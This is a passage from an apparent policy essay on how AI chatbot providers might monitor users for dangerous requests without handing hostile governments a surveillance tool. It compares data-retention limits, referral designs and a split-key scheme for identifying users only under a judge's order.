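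OpenAI learned this by reading a user's private chats and working out who he worked for, which is also how a government would identify a dissident. OpenAI could publish its findings because China has no power over it. A provider that published evidence of repression by its own government would take a much greater risk, as Anthropic's treatment by the Pentagon suggests. Outside investigators can find some of these operations from public posts, as they did with earlier Chinese campaigns, but they would probably have missed the progress reports.

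The same case shows that a government can misuse a monitoring system without controlling it. The operators said they had provoked a dissident called Hui Bo into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. If chatbot providers accepted reports about their users from the public, a government could flood the providers with false ones, so a provider should never treat the number of complaints as evidence.

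### Limits that a hostile government could undo

The table compares how long each limit would be likely to last. The times are rough estimates.

| Limit | What it removes or restricts | State route it closes | Who could undo it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without records | Records and police channel | Demands for stored chats, emergency requests | Provider or state, overnight, for future chats only |
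| Short retention | Older records | Demands for older chats | Provider or court, overnight, for chats not yet deleted |
| Encrypted assistant | Records and police channel | Demands for stored chats, secret direct control | Provider or state, in weeks, and visibly |
| Technical categories | The rule for choosing targets | None, but pressure is easier to spot | Whoever edits the list, in weeks |
| Vetted access | False alarms about experts | None | Provider, at once |
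| High, published threshold | Police channel | None, but overreporting is easier to spot | Provider, overnight, unless it is law |
| Warrant requirement | Police access to records | Subpoenas | Legislature or courts, in months or years |
| Purpose limitation and right to sue | Use of the data | Reuse against minor crimes or protest | Legislature, in months, or days in an emergency |
| Audit of the categories | Secret changes to the rule | Quiet informal pressure | Provider or government, in days |
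| Published outcomes | Hidden errors | None | Provider or a gag order, by the next report |

Only the first three limits would bind a government that ignored its own courts, and they would mainly protect past conversations. A hostile government would have to order a provider to redesign its service before it could read anything. In early 2025, after Britain secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted iCloud backups, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to new British customers. The order weakened their privacy, but customers could see the change and adjust what they stored.

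The other seven limits work only while institutions are reasonably sound. They are still useful, because most misuse of police powers happens in countries with working courts, and in most of the protest cases since 2001 judges or legislators eventually narrowed the power or ruled against its use. Unlike deletion, legal limits can also allow exceptions for emergencies such as a planned shooting.

### Three designs compared

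These limits combine into three broad designs:

| | Block only | Block, with short-lived anonymous records | Identify and refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everyone's messages | By machine | By machine | By machine, and by staff after a flag |
| Identified records | None | None, only a count of flags per numbered account for 30 days | Names and text, sometimes for years |
| Changeable rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
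| Channel to the police | None | None | Yes |
| Protection against repeated attempts | Weak | Fairly good, unless the attacker has many accounts | Good |
| Protection against projects split into small requests | Weak | Moderate, if each request scores slightly high | Good |
| Protection against attackers who already have a weapon | None | None | Some |

Keeping short-lived anonymous records alongside blocking adds a good deal of protection and gives a hostile government very little it can use. Identifying people adds less protection against catastrophic misuse, because the model has already refused to help, but it is the only design that can lead the police to someone who no longer needs a chatbot to do harm.

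A provider could try to keep its records anonymous while leaving a way to identify a user in an extreme case. It could encrypt the link between the account number and the person's identity, and split the key between itself and an independent body that would act only on a judge's order. This is close to Bostrom's proposal to divide control of a surveillance system so that no single party can operate it. The provider could still make a referral when there was specific evidence of a planned killing, but its staff could not browse for names. A government with power over both key holders could still obtain every name, so at least one holder would have to be in a country that the government doesn't control.
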